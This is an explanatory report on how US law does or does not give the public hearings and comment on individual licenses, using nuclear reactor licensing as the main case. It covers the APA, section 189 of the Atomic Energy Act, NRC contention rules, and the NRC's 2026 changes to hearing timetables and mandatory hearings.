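# Statutes That Add Public Hearings or Comment to Individual Licensing and Permitting Decisions

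## What does US law require before an agency approves a single license?

A license, in American administrative law, is an agency's permission for a named applicant to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor or selling a new drug. Federal agencies grant many licenses, usually after dealing only with the applicant. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedures for federal agencies and gives the public almost no role in the approval of a single license. Some statutes add to these defaults. The Atomic Energy Act provides for hearings on reactors, the Clean Air Act for public comment on pollution permits, and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for published studies of environmental effects.

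### Why a license is not a rule

The APA divides most binding agency decisions into rulemaking, which sets policy for the future, and adjudication, which settles the case of a particular party. Licensing falls under adjudication, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines as the process of arriving at an order. An order is any final disposition other than a rule, "but including licensing", and a license includes any permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter "or other form of permission". An official who approves an application is therefore adjudicating, even if nobody opposes it and nobody acts as a judge.

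The term "adjudication" fits some licenses badly. When an agency approves a drug, a dam or a pipeline, it decides one company's application, but the effects on health, the environment and the economy fall on the public at large. In *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (2023), a report for the federal body that studies agency procedure, the law professor Michael Asimow still classes these approvals as adjudication because they respond to an individual application and meet the APA's definition of a license.

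The APA's one general guarantee of public comment, section 553, covers only rules. According to the official text on GovInfo, an agency must ordinarily publish notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It must then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what they submit, and issue a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Section 553 applies when an agency writes a general safety standard for pressure vessels, but not when it approves one company's vessel under that standard.

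Section 554 covers adjudication and sets out a procedure that resembles a civil trial, but it applies only if another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", according to the text reproduced by the National Archives. Courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a statute requires only a "hearing". Even with the full phrase, there are exceptions, including decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections, and the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions. The procedure is also looser for first-time licenses. The agency need not follow section 554's rule separating the staff who investigate from the officials who decide, and it may take evidence in writing if that harms no party.

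Most agency decisions about particular parties don't meet that threshold. In *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Harrington and Sheffner (2021) place the "vast majority" of federal adjudications outside the formal model. Lawyers call these informal adjudication, a residual category with no procedure of its own. Asimow's examples range from a forest ranger's choice of who gets the last campsite to the approval of new drugs and the chartering of banks.

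### What is left for an ordinary license

Suppose a statute forbids the sale of any new industrial solvent without an agency's approval. The statute directs the agency to approve solvents that are reasonably safe and does not provide for public comment or a hearing. A manufacturer submits 900 pages of its own test results. Agency scientists read the file, request one more test and approve the solvent four months later. The workers who will breathe the fumes and a university chemist who has evidence that the solvent damages the liver first hear of the application when the agency announces its approval.

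The agency has followed the APA. Three of the Act's provisions apply to an ordinary license like this one, but they do little to help outsiders.

Section 555(b) is the only one of the three that a member of the public can invoke while an application is pending without first being denied something. In the text on GovInfo, an "interested person may appear" before an agency or its responsible employees to present an issue, "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". The provision does not require the agency to announce applications, so it helps only people who already know about one. It is also unclear what appearing involves. The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA suggests a chance to confer with a responsible official, but Asimow considers it unsettled whether the right extends beyond written submissions. A "party" has a firmer right to appear, without the qualification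 about public business, but parties are those whom the agency names or admits, or who have a legal right to be admitted. In the solvent case, that means the manufacturer.

Under section 555(e), an agency that denies anyone's written request in a proceeding must give prompt notice of the denial and, unless the reason is obvious or the agency is affirming an earlier denial, a brief statement of the grounds. Applicants are the most likely to use this provision, but outsiders have used it too. Asimow cites a 2010 appeals court decision, *Butte County v. Hogen*, which required a federal official to explain the summary rejection of a county's objection in a dispute over an Indian tribe's historical connection to land. A 1988 decision required the federal bank regulator to give reasons for refusing a public hearing on a bank merger. If the chemist had written in time to ask the agency to refuse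 the solvent, she could have claimed a similar explanation, perhaps a paragraph long. She made no request, and section 555(e) does not require an agency to explain an approval that denies nobody's request.

Section 558(c) is the APA's only provision written specifically for licenses. Under the National Archives text, the agency must act "with due regard for" the rights of "interested parties or adversely affected persons", but it only has to complete the proceedings that other law already requires, and then decide, within a reasonable time. Other law requires no proceedings for the solvent. The rest of the section gives rights to license holders, with no matching rights for neighbors, workers or customers. Before an agency withdraws or suspends a license, it must ordinarily give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it, except where the holder acted willfully or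 where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A holder who applies for renewal on time also keeps a license for a continuing activity until the agency decides.

### Why courts do not fill the gap

For a time in the 1970s, it seemed that judges might require procedures that Congress had not. The Supreme Court ruled this out in a case about nuclear waste. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, had written a rule on how to count the environmental effects of the uranium fuel cycle when licensing a plant. It held a two-day hearing on the rule but did not allow opponents discovery (access to the other side's evidence) or cross-examination. A federal appeals court found the procedures inadequate and threw out the rule, and with it the basis for one plant's operating license.

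Justice William Rehnquist wrote the opinion reversing that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). He held that agencies may grant more procedure than the APA requires, but that courts are "generally not free to impose" it. The environmental group that had challenged the rule argued that the APA set only minimum requirements, and that judges could demand more on technical questions or issues of great public importance. Rehnquist accepted that important matters might deserve fuller procedures, but he concluded from the legislative history that this judgment was left to the agency.

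Rehnquist's reasons were largely practical. If judges could decide afterward that a better procedure had been available, agencies could not predict the outcome of review and would protect themselves by holding a full trial every time. He also rejected the assumption that more procedure automatically produces a better record. The opinion acknowledges that constitutional due process may require more procedure when a decision singles out a very small number of people on individual grounds. Rehnquist did not rule out other exceptions, but he expected them to be "extremely rare".

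In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. The LTV Corp* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Vermont Yankee*, which concerned a rule, to individual decisions, including licenses. The agency, which insures private pensions, had ordered LTV's terminated pension plans restored. An appeals court held that the agency should first have shown LTV the material it was relying on, given the company a chance to rebut it, and explained its reasoning under ascertainable standards. The Supreme Court reversed because the lower court had identified no provision in the pension statute or the APA that gave LTV those rights, LTV had not claimed them under the Due Process Clause, and section 555 already contained the "minimal requirements" for informal adjudication.

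The APA gave LTV no right to see and answer the evidence, even though the company's own money was at stake, so a worker or neighbor who objects to somebody else's license can hardly expect that right. Due process is unlikely to help them either, because it protects people when the government takes life, liberty or property, and a general interest in safety does not usually count as any of these. Butte County, which had won its explanation in 2010, returned to the same court in 2018. Harrington and Sheffner report that the court then found "no blanket obligation" on an agency to accept rebuttal evidence in an informal adjudication.

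After the license issues, a person with legal standing can still sue and argue that the approval was arbitrary. The agency must then be able to explain its reasoning as it stood at the time, and a court that cannot follow the explanation will normally send the matter back for a better one. For the solvent, this is a check on careless reading of the file, but it is a poor substitute for participation. The court ordinarily judges the approval on the record the agency had, which contains the manufacturer's evidence and the staff's notes on it but not the chemist's findings.

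### Five forms of participation

Congress can give outsiders a role in several different ways. The important difference between them is what the agency has to do in return.

**Written comment** is the least burdensome procedure for everyone. Anyone may comment without a lawyer or a personal stake. The agency must publish something to comment on, often a draft of the permit it intends to issue. If the statute is modeled on section 553, the agency must also consider the comments and explain its decision, and courts expect it to answer the significant points. It does not have to side with the majority of commenters, and it may rely on evidence that no commenter mentioned.

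At a **public meeting**, people address officials in person. The Atomic Energy Commission's fuel-cycle hearing was close to this, despite its name. As Rehnquist describes it, the Commission released its staff study and the background documents beforehand, accepted written and oral statements, made a transcript public and kept the record open for another 30 days. Only the Commission could question the speakers. The APA has no general standard for such meetings, so an agency must do only what the particular statute or regulation requires, which may be little more than attending and listening.

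A **trial-type hearing with party status** puts the heaviest duties on the agency. Under section 556, a party may present evidence, rebut the other side's evidence and conduct the cross-examination needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". The license applicant, as the proponent of the order, normally carries the burden of proof. The transcript and filed papers become the "exclusive record for decision" (National Archives text), so the agency cannot base its approval on a private conversation with the applicant. The agency must also issue findings and conclusions.

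Party status is also demanding for outsiders. Together with *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court decided a case about two reactors at Midland, Michigan. One group opposing the reactors had directed more than 300 written questions to the government's reactor safety advisers and raised 119 environmental objections, but then stayed away from the later hearings. The Commission held that opponents who wanted it to explore a novel issue had to state the issue specifically and bring some evidence, and the Court agreed.

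A **petition to deny or object** is a written request asking the agency to refuse a particular license, or asking an official with the power to block the license to do so. If the licensing statute doesn't specify how to treat such a petition, the agency must give only the prompt notice and brief reasons required by section 555(e). A statute can require much more, such as a reasoned decision on each objection by a fixed date. A petition has an advantage over a comment because it makes a specific request that the agency or official must grant or deny.

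In a **published environmental review**, the agency itself first studies the effects of its proposed decision and the alternatives, then publishes the result. At Midland, the Commission's staff issued a draft environmental impact statement (the detailed study that NEPA requires for major federal actions with significant environmental effects), received the opponents' comments and revised the draft before completing it. The review gives the public information that the applicant might never have volunteered. The statute and regulations in force determine whether people also have a right to comment.

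### Where a right to participate comes from

Congress can most directly require any of these forms for a particular kind of approval in the licensing statute itself. If Congress created a license for AI models without specifying the procedure, the agency would start from the same minimal default as the solvent regulator. A separate statute that applies to many agencies, such as NEPA, can also add a duty, but courts will not extend that duty beyond the statute's text. The challengers in *Vermont Yankee* argued that NEPA justified extra procedures, and Rehnquist answered that it imposes only those in its plain language.

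The agency's own regulations are the third source. An agency must obey procedural regulations that it adopted voluntarily while they are in effect. Asimow ranks this as perhaps the most important constraint on informal adjudication. But section 553, as published on GovInfo, exempts "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice" from notice and comment unless another statute requires notice or a hearing. An agency can therefore often repeal a rule that provides for public hearings or comment without seeking comment on the repeal. A court could still ask whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, and *Vermont Yankee* left open whether judges might correct a "totally unjustified departure" from settled, long-standing procedures. These protections are less certain than a statute, which only Congress can repeal.

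The Administrative Conference of the United States, for which Asimow wrote, recommended in 2023 that agencies set out in regulations the procedure for each type of adjudication they conduct without an evidentiary hearing. It also recommended notice of initial decisions, reasons, and a chance to submit evidence and argument. These protections are for the "parties", so the agency in the solvent example could adopt all the recommendations and still hear only from the manufacturer.

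## How can a member of the public force a hearing on a reactor license?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets a person whose interest a reactor license may affect demand a hearing on it, a right the APA does not provide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, must grant the hearing. The right is still in the statute, but courts, Congress and the agency have all attached conditions to it since the 1970s. The latest conditions, in a rule that took effect on December 3, 2026, give challengers much less time.

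### The right in section 189

The right comes from section 189(a)(1)(A) of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The Commission "shall grant a hearing" if a "person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" requests one, and "shall admit any such person as a party". This applies to any proceeding "for the granting, suspending, revoking, or amending of any license or construction permit", to applications to transfer control of a license, and to rulemakings about the activities of license holders.

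This sentence requires a hearing only if somebody asks for one and there is a proceeding of a listed kind. The Act separately requires a hearing on every reactor construction permit, with or without a request. A resident who believes that a running reactor has become dangerous can petition the NRC to act, but the NRC can refuse without a hearing, because it has not begun a proceeding to change the license. If the NRC does order a change, a resident who wants a stronger one may still be unable to get a hearing. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the agency to limit the hearing on such an order to whether the order should stand.

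A party can submit evidence, receive documents that the other side must disclose on the disputed points, propose questions for the opposing witnesses, and appeal. Someone who is not a party may be able to make a short statement to the judges, but it is not evidence and nobody has to answer it.

### Showing a personal stake

Suppose a company proposes to build a reactor 12 miles upriver from a farmer's home. The company has applied for a combined license, which authorizes both construction and operation, and the NRC has not already approved its reactor design. The farmer thinks the company has underestimated how high the river can rise. She finds the notice of the application in the Federal Register, with a deadline for requesting a hearing.

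A member of the public who wants a hearing must file electronically. The NRC's hearing rules, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Rules of General Applicability*, require her to first obtain a digital credential from the agency. Her filing must go through by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the day it is due. By signing, she certifies that her statements are true to the best of her knowledge and that she is not filing to cause delay.

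The request must show standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake. Under the test the NRC borrows from federal courts, the challenger must face a concrete injury that the license would cause and that a favorable decision could prevent. A person can hardly prove that an unbuilt reactor will injure her in particular, so in cases about building or operating a power reactor, the NRC presumes standing for anyone who lives or regularly spends time within about 50 miles of the site. The farmer, 12 miles away, qualifies without having to describe how an accident would reach her.

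In a 1989 ruling on the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the Commission limited the presumption to construction, operation and major changes with an obvious potential for consequences beyond the site. A neighbor who objects to a minor amendment has to explain how it could harm her. An electricity customer does not have standing based on a fear of higher bills, because the NRC treats the Act as protecting health, safety and the environment rather than household budgets. An environmental group can rely on the standing of a member who lives nearby and has authorized the group to act for her. A state, county or federally recognized tribe with the site inside its boundaries does not have to prove standing.

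### Stating a contention

To get a hearing, the farmer must have standing and submit at least one admissible contention, which is a specific and supported objection to the application. Section 189 refers only to an affected interest and does not mention contentions, so a reader could fairly conclude that anyone with such an interest is entitled to become a party.

The appeals court in Washington rejected that reading in *BPI v. AEC* (1974), brought by the Chicago group Business and Professional People for the Public Interest. It held that section 189 gives nobody an automatic right to intervene, and that the agency may first require a would-be party to specify the basis of the request. A practical argument for this rule is that a panel cannot take evidence on general opposition to nuclear power, and an applicant cannot prepare an answer to an objection that nobody has stated. But the ruling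 also let the agency decide how much a challenger must know before she has seen anything beyond the public file.

The agency used that control in 1989, when it issued a rule requiring challengers to support each contention with facts or expert opinion and to provide enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant. Before then, a challenger had to state the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity but did not have to support it with evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, and the same appeals court upheld it in 1990.

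The requirements are now in section 2.309 of the NRC's regulations. The farmer must state the issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis. The issue must be within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC must make. She must also supply the supporting facts or expert opinion, with references, and identify the part of the application she disputes or the information she thinks it wrongly omits.

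Suppose a farmer writes that climate change will make the river flood more often and that the reactor is therefore unsafe. A licensing board would almost certainly reject that argument. In a stronger version, she would cite the chapter of the application in which the company calculates the highest likely flood, and point out that its rainfall records stop in 1990. She would attach a statement from a hydrologist who repeated the calculation with records up to 2025 and found that the water would reach the emergency pumps. She would also cite the NRC regulation that requires safety equipment to withstand the most severe natural events on record in the area, with a margin. Raising the same concern this way requires weeks of work by somebody with the right training, before she knows whether she will get a hearing.

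However well supported, a contention may not attack an NRC regulation unless the agency waives the regulation for that case. The NRC can therefore settle a question for all plants by rule and largely take it out of individual hearings. For license renewals, for example, the agency relies on a generic environmental analysis that covers severe accidents. A federal appeals court upheld this practice in July 2026, according to *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026).

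In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the appeals court in Washington limited the NRC's control over hearings by striking down a rule that kept the results of emergency-preparedness exercises out of licensing hearings. The NRC treated successful exercises as relevant to whether a plant should operate, so it had to let parties contest the results. Under this decision and *BPI*, the agency may decide how a challenger must raise an issue, but it may not rely on a fact in a licensing decision and deny any hearing on it.

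### From the licensing board to the courts

The farmer's request goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which usually consists of one lawyer and two technical experts. The company and the NRC's staff file answers, which may argue that she lacks standing or that her contention is defective, and she may reply. If the board finds that she has standing and admits at least one contention, the application becomes a contested case.

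The hearing covers only the contentions the board has admitted. The farmer can contest the flood calculation but not the evacuation plan, unless she has a separate contention on it. The NRC's staff reviews the rest of the application without her. At the hearing, both sides submit most of their evidence in writing, and if the judges hear witnesses in person, they do most of the questioning themselves. The company has the burden of proof because it is the applicant.

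The board can reject her contention, or find that the application is inadequate and withhold approval until the company corrects it. If she contends that the application left out an analysis, the company can supply it before the board rules, and her contention lapses. She would have to file a new one to dispute the analysis itself.

A party who loses can petition the five-member Commission for review, but the Commission may decline. If the board denied the whole hearing request at the outset, the challenger can appeal to the Commission immediately. After the agency's final decision, a party has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. These challenges don't necessarily stop the project. According to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even while an appeal is pending. The company can therefore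 receive its license and start building while the challenger is still drafting an appeal.

### Amendments that take effect before the hearing

Reactors run for decades, and their owners regularly ask the NRC to amend their licenses. The right to a hearing under Section 189 also covers amendments, but a dispute over one of them led Congress to limit that right.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania left radioactive krypton gas inside the damaged reactor's building. In 1980 the NRC changed the license terms so that the owner could release the gas into the air. Steven Sholly, a local resident, and others asked for a hearing. The NRC allowed the release without one because it had found that the license change involved "no significant hazards consideration".

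That phrase was already in the statute, but for a narrower purpose. Under the U.S. Code, such a finding allows the Commission to dispense with 30 days' notice and publication in the Federal Register. In *Sholly v. NRC* (1980), the appeals court in Washington held that, even with this finding, the NRC had to hold any requested hearing before the amendment took effect. Under that ruling, one qualified objector could have delayed even a routine amendment until the hearing ended.

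Congress responded to the *Sholly* decision in January 1983, and the Supreme Court then set the decision aside. Section 189(a)(2) now lets the Commission "issue and make immediately effective" an amendment to an operating license once it finds no significant hazards consideration, even if a hearing request is pending. The NRC's regulations allow that finding if the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the agency has already evaluated, could not create a new or different kind of accident, and would not significantly reduce a margin of safety.

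The public can ordinarily comment on the proposed finding, but the regulations have long barred anyone from demanding a hearing on it. The finding postpones the hearing on the amendment itself. An objector keeps her right to that later hearing, and if she wins, the NRC can reverse or modify the amendment. That remedy is adequate for many amendments, but it would have been useless at Three Mile Island, because the krypton could not be recovered once it had left the building.

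### What remains open when a finished reactor is ready to start

Traditionally, a company obtained a construction permit, built the reactor and then applied for an operating license, and opponents could seek a hearing at both licensing stages. The second hearing could come after the company had spent billions of dollars. Some applicants still use this route, but a combined license settles most questions before construction.

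Section 189(a)(1)(B), which Congress added in 1992, applies when a plant with a combined license is ready to start. The license contains acceptance criteria, the measurable results that inspections and tests must show before the plant may operate. The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before fuel is first loaded, and anyone whose interests may be affected by the plant's operation then has 60 days to request a hearing. The hearing is limited to whether the plant as built meets the acceptance criteria, or will meet them when completed.

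The request must make a prima facie case, meaning it must contain enough evidence to succeed if nobody rebuts it. It must show that one or more criteria "have not been, or will not be met", and identify specific consequences for the plant's operation that would undermine adequate protection of the public. If the farmer lost on the flood calculation years earlier, she can't reopen it here. She could argue that contractors built the flood wall lower than the license requires and explain why the missing height matters, but she would need measurements from a construction site she doesn't control.

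Even if the Commission grants a hearing, it must allow the reactor to operate in the meantime if it concludes that the plant can do so safely. The Commission chooses whether the hearing is formal or informal. It must try, "to the maximum possible extent", to decide within 180 days of the notice or by the expected date of fuel loading, whichever is later. The statute expressly excludes the start of operation under a combined license from the broader hearing right in subparagraph (A).

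### The timetable since December 2026

Congress wrote the two restrictions on amendments and combined licenses into the Act, but the NRC made the newest change on its own. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) had already overhauled its procedures to make hearings "more effective and efficient" and to fit them to different kinds of licensing. The agency now expects another wave of applications and faces shorter deadlines for deciding them. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, requires a final decision on certain combined licenses within 25 months after the NRC accepts the application for review. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 shortened this to 18 months for any new reactor and set a one-year limit for decisions on extending the life of an existing one. According to the NRC, its hearing milestones would have overrun those limits in most cases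 "by a significant margin", and actual hearings sometimes ran well past the milestones.

The NRC published its final rule on November 3, 2026, and it applies to proceedings that the agency announces on or after December 3. The rule sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. Every hearing notice must now include a target completion date, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement. The figures below come from *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's detailed account of the rule.

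| Track | Typical applications | Days to request a hearing | Target completion, in days after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The most complex cases, such as a new reactor without an approved design | 60 | 262 |
| Focused | Most license renewals and most amendments that the license holder requests | 45 | 217 |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a reactor's licensed power, among others | 30 | 147 to 162 |

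The farmer's case belongs on the Standard track. If the NRC publishes the notice on Monday, January 4, 2027, her calendar looks like this.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 4 | The NRC publishes the hearing notice |
| 60 | March 5 | Last day to request a hearing and submit contentions |
| 85 | March 30 | The company's and the staff's answers are due |
| 92 | April 6 | The farmer's reply is due |
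| 127 | May 11 | The board rules on standing and contentions |
| 262 | September 23 | The board decides the flood contention |
| 282 | October 13 | Last day to petition the Commission for review |

Most of these intervals come from Gayed's account: 60 days for the request, 30 to 35 for the ruling after the reply, 135 for the decision and 20 for the petition. The 25 days for answers and seven for the reply come from section 2.309 as it stood before the rule. With a 35-day ruling, the total is exactly 262 days. The eCFR's counting method excludes the day of the notice and moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday to the next working day.

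A board can extend its decision deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". The old model schedule allowed about nine months from the event that triggered the evidentiary phase to the board's decision, and Gayed quotes the NRC as admitting that this phase took "substantially longer" on average. The new rule allows about four and a half months for this phase on the Standard track. Most full proceedings should take 11 to 13.5 months, which presumably leaves time for Commission review or for contentions that arise later.

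The rule also requires hearings to begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. Previously, they generally did not begin until the NRC's staff had finished reviewing the application. Gayed lists two exceptions: when the staff cannot yet take a position, and when a party plans to ask the board to resolve the contention without a hearing. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, expects that some hearings could start within weeks.

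An early hearing helps the farmer because the company can still change the design cheaply. But the board may rule on the flood issue before the staff publishes its full safety evaluation, which she could have used under the old sequence to test the company's figures. Parties may raise new contentions when new information appears, and the March version of the rule allowed time for two full rounds of contentions, one after the other. It also set a date after which a new contention would have to meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record, which the NRC described as a way to admit only "critical issues". Under the same proposal, a late contention would not count as pending until the board had found good cause for the delay, so that nobody could hold up a license merely by filing one.

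Several smaller changes save work for the agency and the applicant, and some leave the challenger with less information. The staff no longer has to compile a hearing file, and the parties generally do not have to disclose internal text and voice messages. Oral hearings are no longer the default. The NRC argued in March that technology had made far more information available to everyone, which reduced the need for formal disclosure. This argument is persuasive for the application, which is largely public, but less so for internal messages, which a challenger can't find online.

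The NRC also dropped two proposals that would have burdened challengers more. One would have split standing and the admissibility of contentions into separate rounds. The other would have required challengers to present more of their evidence and argument at the start, so the farmer would have needed something close to her hydrologist's full testimony within 60 days. Because it dropped the second proposal, the NRC added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines. People without lawyers may still represent themselves. Opponents of nuclear power objected to the proposal, and so did Pillsbury (2026), a law firm with more than 60 years of experience in these cases. It supported faster licensing but warned the NRC of "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes".

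Gayed concludes that the final rule shortens the process without making the entry requirements stricter. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, likewise says the rule "preserves public participation", according to Newsroom America. Both are right about the legal tests, since the rule changes neither standing nor the standard for admitting a contention, but short deadlines also make it harder to participate. The law firm Morgan Lewis, on its nuclear regulation blog *Up & Atom*, expects the deadlines to demand more effort earlier in the case, especially once a board grants a hearing. A utility with lawyers and engineers on staff can do that extra work more easily than a farmer who has to find a hydrologist, and the difference is greatest on the Expedited track, where the farmer would have 30 days.

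Section 189(a)(1)(A) sets no deadlines for any of these steps, so the NRC could shorten its deadlines without an act of Congress. The agency proposed the rule on March 3, 2026, and it took effect nine months later. A future Commission could lengthen the deadlines again by rulemaking, or shorten them further as long as a court still recognized the remaining process as a hearing.

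## What does the word "hearing" in a statute guarantee?

The Atomic Energy Act does not define "hearing", so what the right to one guarantees depends on how the NRC and the courts interpret the word. The Act requires a hearing on a new reactor even if nobody asks for one. Congress has not changed the core wording of that requirement since 1962, but regulators have met it in very different ways, including trials that ran for years, question sessions before the commissioners and exchanges of documents. Since June 2026, their policy has been to meet it with a staff-run public meeting at which each speaker gets five minutes.

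### A hearing that nobody has to request

Besides the hearing an affected person can request, section 189(a)(1)(A) requires the NRC to "hold a hearing after thirty days' notice" on each application to build a commercial reactor. Lawyers call this the mandatory hearing. The NRC also holds one for combined licenses and for early site permits, which approve a location in advance, because it regards each as containing all or part of a construction permit.

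Congress created the mandatory hearing in 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A year earlier, the Commission had let a company start building an experimental type of reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of the Commission's safety advisers, whose report it kept from the public. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the requirement to concern in Congress about this double role and a lack of transparency.

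At first, the requirement covered applications both to build and to operate a reactor. In 1962 Congress narrowed it to construction permits. If a reactor had gone through a hearing before construction, the Commission could issue the operating license without another hearing, unless an affected person asked for one. The same law authorized the licensing boards.

### From trials to paper

The boards ran the early mandatory hearings and examined a wide range of issues in detail. Many of these hearings took years, partly because companies made major changes to their applications partway through, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*.

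The federal appeals court in Washington widened these hearings in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971). NEPA was then new, and the Commission's rules told boards to consider environmental effects only if somebody raised them. If nobody did, no board member had to weigh the environmental study. The court held that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" of NEPA made "a mockery of the Act", and that boards had to consider environmental issues on their own initiative, as they already did with safety. In 1972 the Commission added a list of environmental findings to its regulations. The officials presiding at a mandatory hearing had to decide, among other things, whether the staff's environmental review was adequate, weigh costs against benefits, and determine whether the permit should issue.

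After the 1970s, the NRC held only a few mandatory hearings in 30 years. When companies began applying again in the mid-2000s, the Commission treated the hearing as a sufficiency review, in which the presiding officials asked whether the staff had reviewed the reactor properly and did not investigate it themselves. In a 2005 decision on a site in Clinton, Illinois, the Commission gave the staff "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding on uncontested matters". In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licenses themselves instead of leaving them to the boards.

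The public could watch these hearings but not take part. The hearings could still change a license. In September 2011 the commissioners spent two days questioning the company and the staff about two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The following February they voted four to one to approve the licenses, and added a condition on the inspection and testing of valves in the emergency cooling system. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licenses did not require the company to make the safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima accident. Neighbors did not have to draft a contention to get this second review of the staff's work.

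In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began conducting the whole hearing in writing, with submissions from the applicant and the staff. It used this format for Kemmerer Unit 1, a power reactor, and for the Hermes 2 test reactor.

### Five minutes per speaker

The NRC then gave up the sufficiency review altogether, in two steps. The first was *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect on May 15, 2026. It deleted the environmental findings that dated from *Calvert Cliffs*, took mandatory hearings out of the agency's rules for adjudications, and removed language that tied issuing early site permits and combined licenses to holding a hearing. The NRC classified these changes as procedural and adopted them without notice and comment, under the exemption in section 553.

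The second step was the June 8 policy statement. The NRC did not seek comment on that either, reasoning that the public could take part in each future hearing. According to Exchange Monitor (2026), a trade publication, the policy applied immediately, including to applications already under review.

The commissioners no longer preside over the hearing, having delegated it to the agency's senior staff official, who may delegate it further. A staff facilitator runs it with at least one senior manager in the room. The staff should hold it near the proposed site but generally not on the applicant's premises. Presentations take up to an hour, of which the applicant may use half, and members of the public can then speak or ask questions for up to three hours. That leaves time for at most 36 five-minute turns, and fewer if the staff answer questions on the spot, as they should under the policy where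 practicable. The staff publish a summary with answers to any questions they could not answer then, and they accept written comments for another two weeks.

All this happens about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application for review. By then, the farmer from the earlier example can read the company's flood calculation, which she distrusts, and she can ask at the hearing why the rainfall records stop in 1990. The staff won't have decided yet whether to accept those records, so she can't ask whether they were right to, and their safety evaluation may be many months away. The Commission expects the staff to use the public's comments in their review "as appropriate", but the policy does not require them to answer each comment or issue findings after the hearing.

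The early date does help her in one way, since she might use the staff's answers at the meeting to draft her contentions. The NRC may announce the application, the mandatory hearing and the deadline for requesting a contested hearing in a single notice. If it publishes that notice on January 4, 2027, the meeting could take place as early as February 3, a month before her contentions are due. But what she says at the meeting is not a contention and does not make her a party. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that only parties can challenge an NRC licensing decision in an appeals court, and that Texas had not become a party by commenting on a draft environmental study.

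The NRC argues that the change "expands the opportunities for members of the public to participate". This is true in a narrow sense, because the previous format gave the public no chance to speak. The agency also cites a 1957 congressional staff study that recommended letting people give their views early without the burdens of a contested case. In the announcement, which Newsroom America reprinted, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says earlier hearings give the public "greater visibility into licensing decisions".

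TMIA, a campaign group formed over the Three Mile Island plant, takes the opposite view in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*. It objects that the hearing now comes before the safety and environmental reviews exist and produces no findings or binding outcome. Both descriptions are accurate, because the public gained a chance to speak but lost a check that senior officials used to make on its behalf. The chance to speak is a poor replacement for that check. A comment in the first month can point the staff to a problem, but only someone who looks at the finished review can tell whether they dealt with it.

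The NRC considers that check unnecessary. It has had no promotional role since 1975, its staff have decades of experience with an industry that now runs 94 reactors, and it puts most of its documents online. The staff must still bring significant issues to the commissioners during the review, and an independent committee still advises on reactor safety. These points are stronger for familiar designs than for the new types of reactor that many companies now want to build, which have little or no operating record.

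### The NRC's legal case, and the bills in Congress

The NRC argues that Section 189 requires a hearing after 30 days' notice, and that the Act gives no other direction on the process, scope or timing of a mandatory hearing. It adds that the Act lists no findings that the hearing must produce. On this reading, the sufficiency review was a policy choice by earlier commissioners, and later commissioners could drop it.

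*Calvert Cliffs* was the main obstacle. The NRC reads the decision as requiring that if officials make safety findings in a hearing, they must make environmental findings there too. It removed the list of safety findings from its regulations in 2007 but kept the environmental list for another 19 years. Because there were no safety findings left to match, the agency concluded that it could delete the environmental ones. This is a fair reading of a decision about how NEPA fits into an agency's existing review. The result is still odd, because the court wanted to stop officials from ignoring environmental issues in uncontested hearings, and the NRC no longer decides any issues in them.

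Two bills, H.R. 5549 in the House and S. 1757 in the Senate, would repeal the mandatory hearing for reactors and a separate one for uranium enrichment plants. Soon after the policy statement, Morgan Lewis listed both as introduced. If Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to introduce them again. For reactors, neither bill would add much to what the NRC has already done. The staff would no longer have to hold an evening hearing near the site, and a future Commission could not bring back the old review under the same clause.

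### How courts have read hearing clauses

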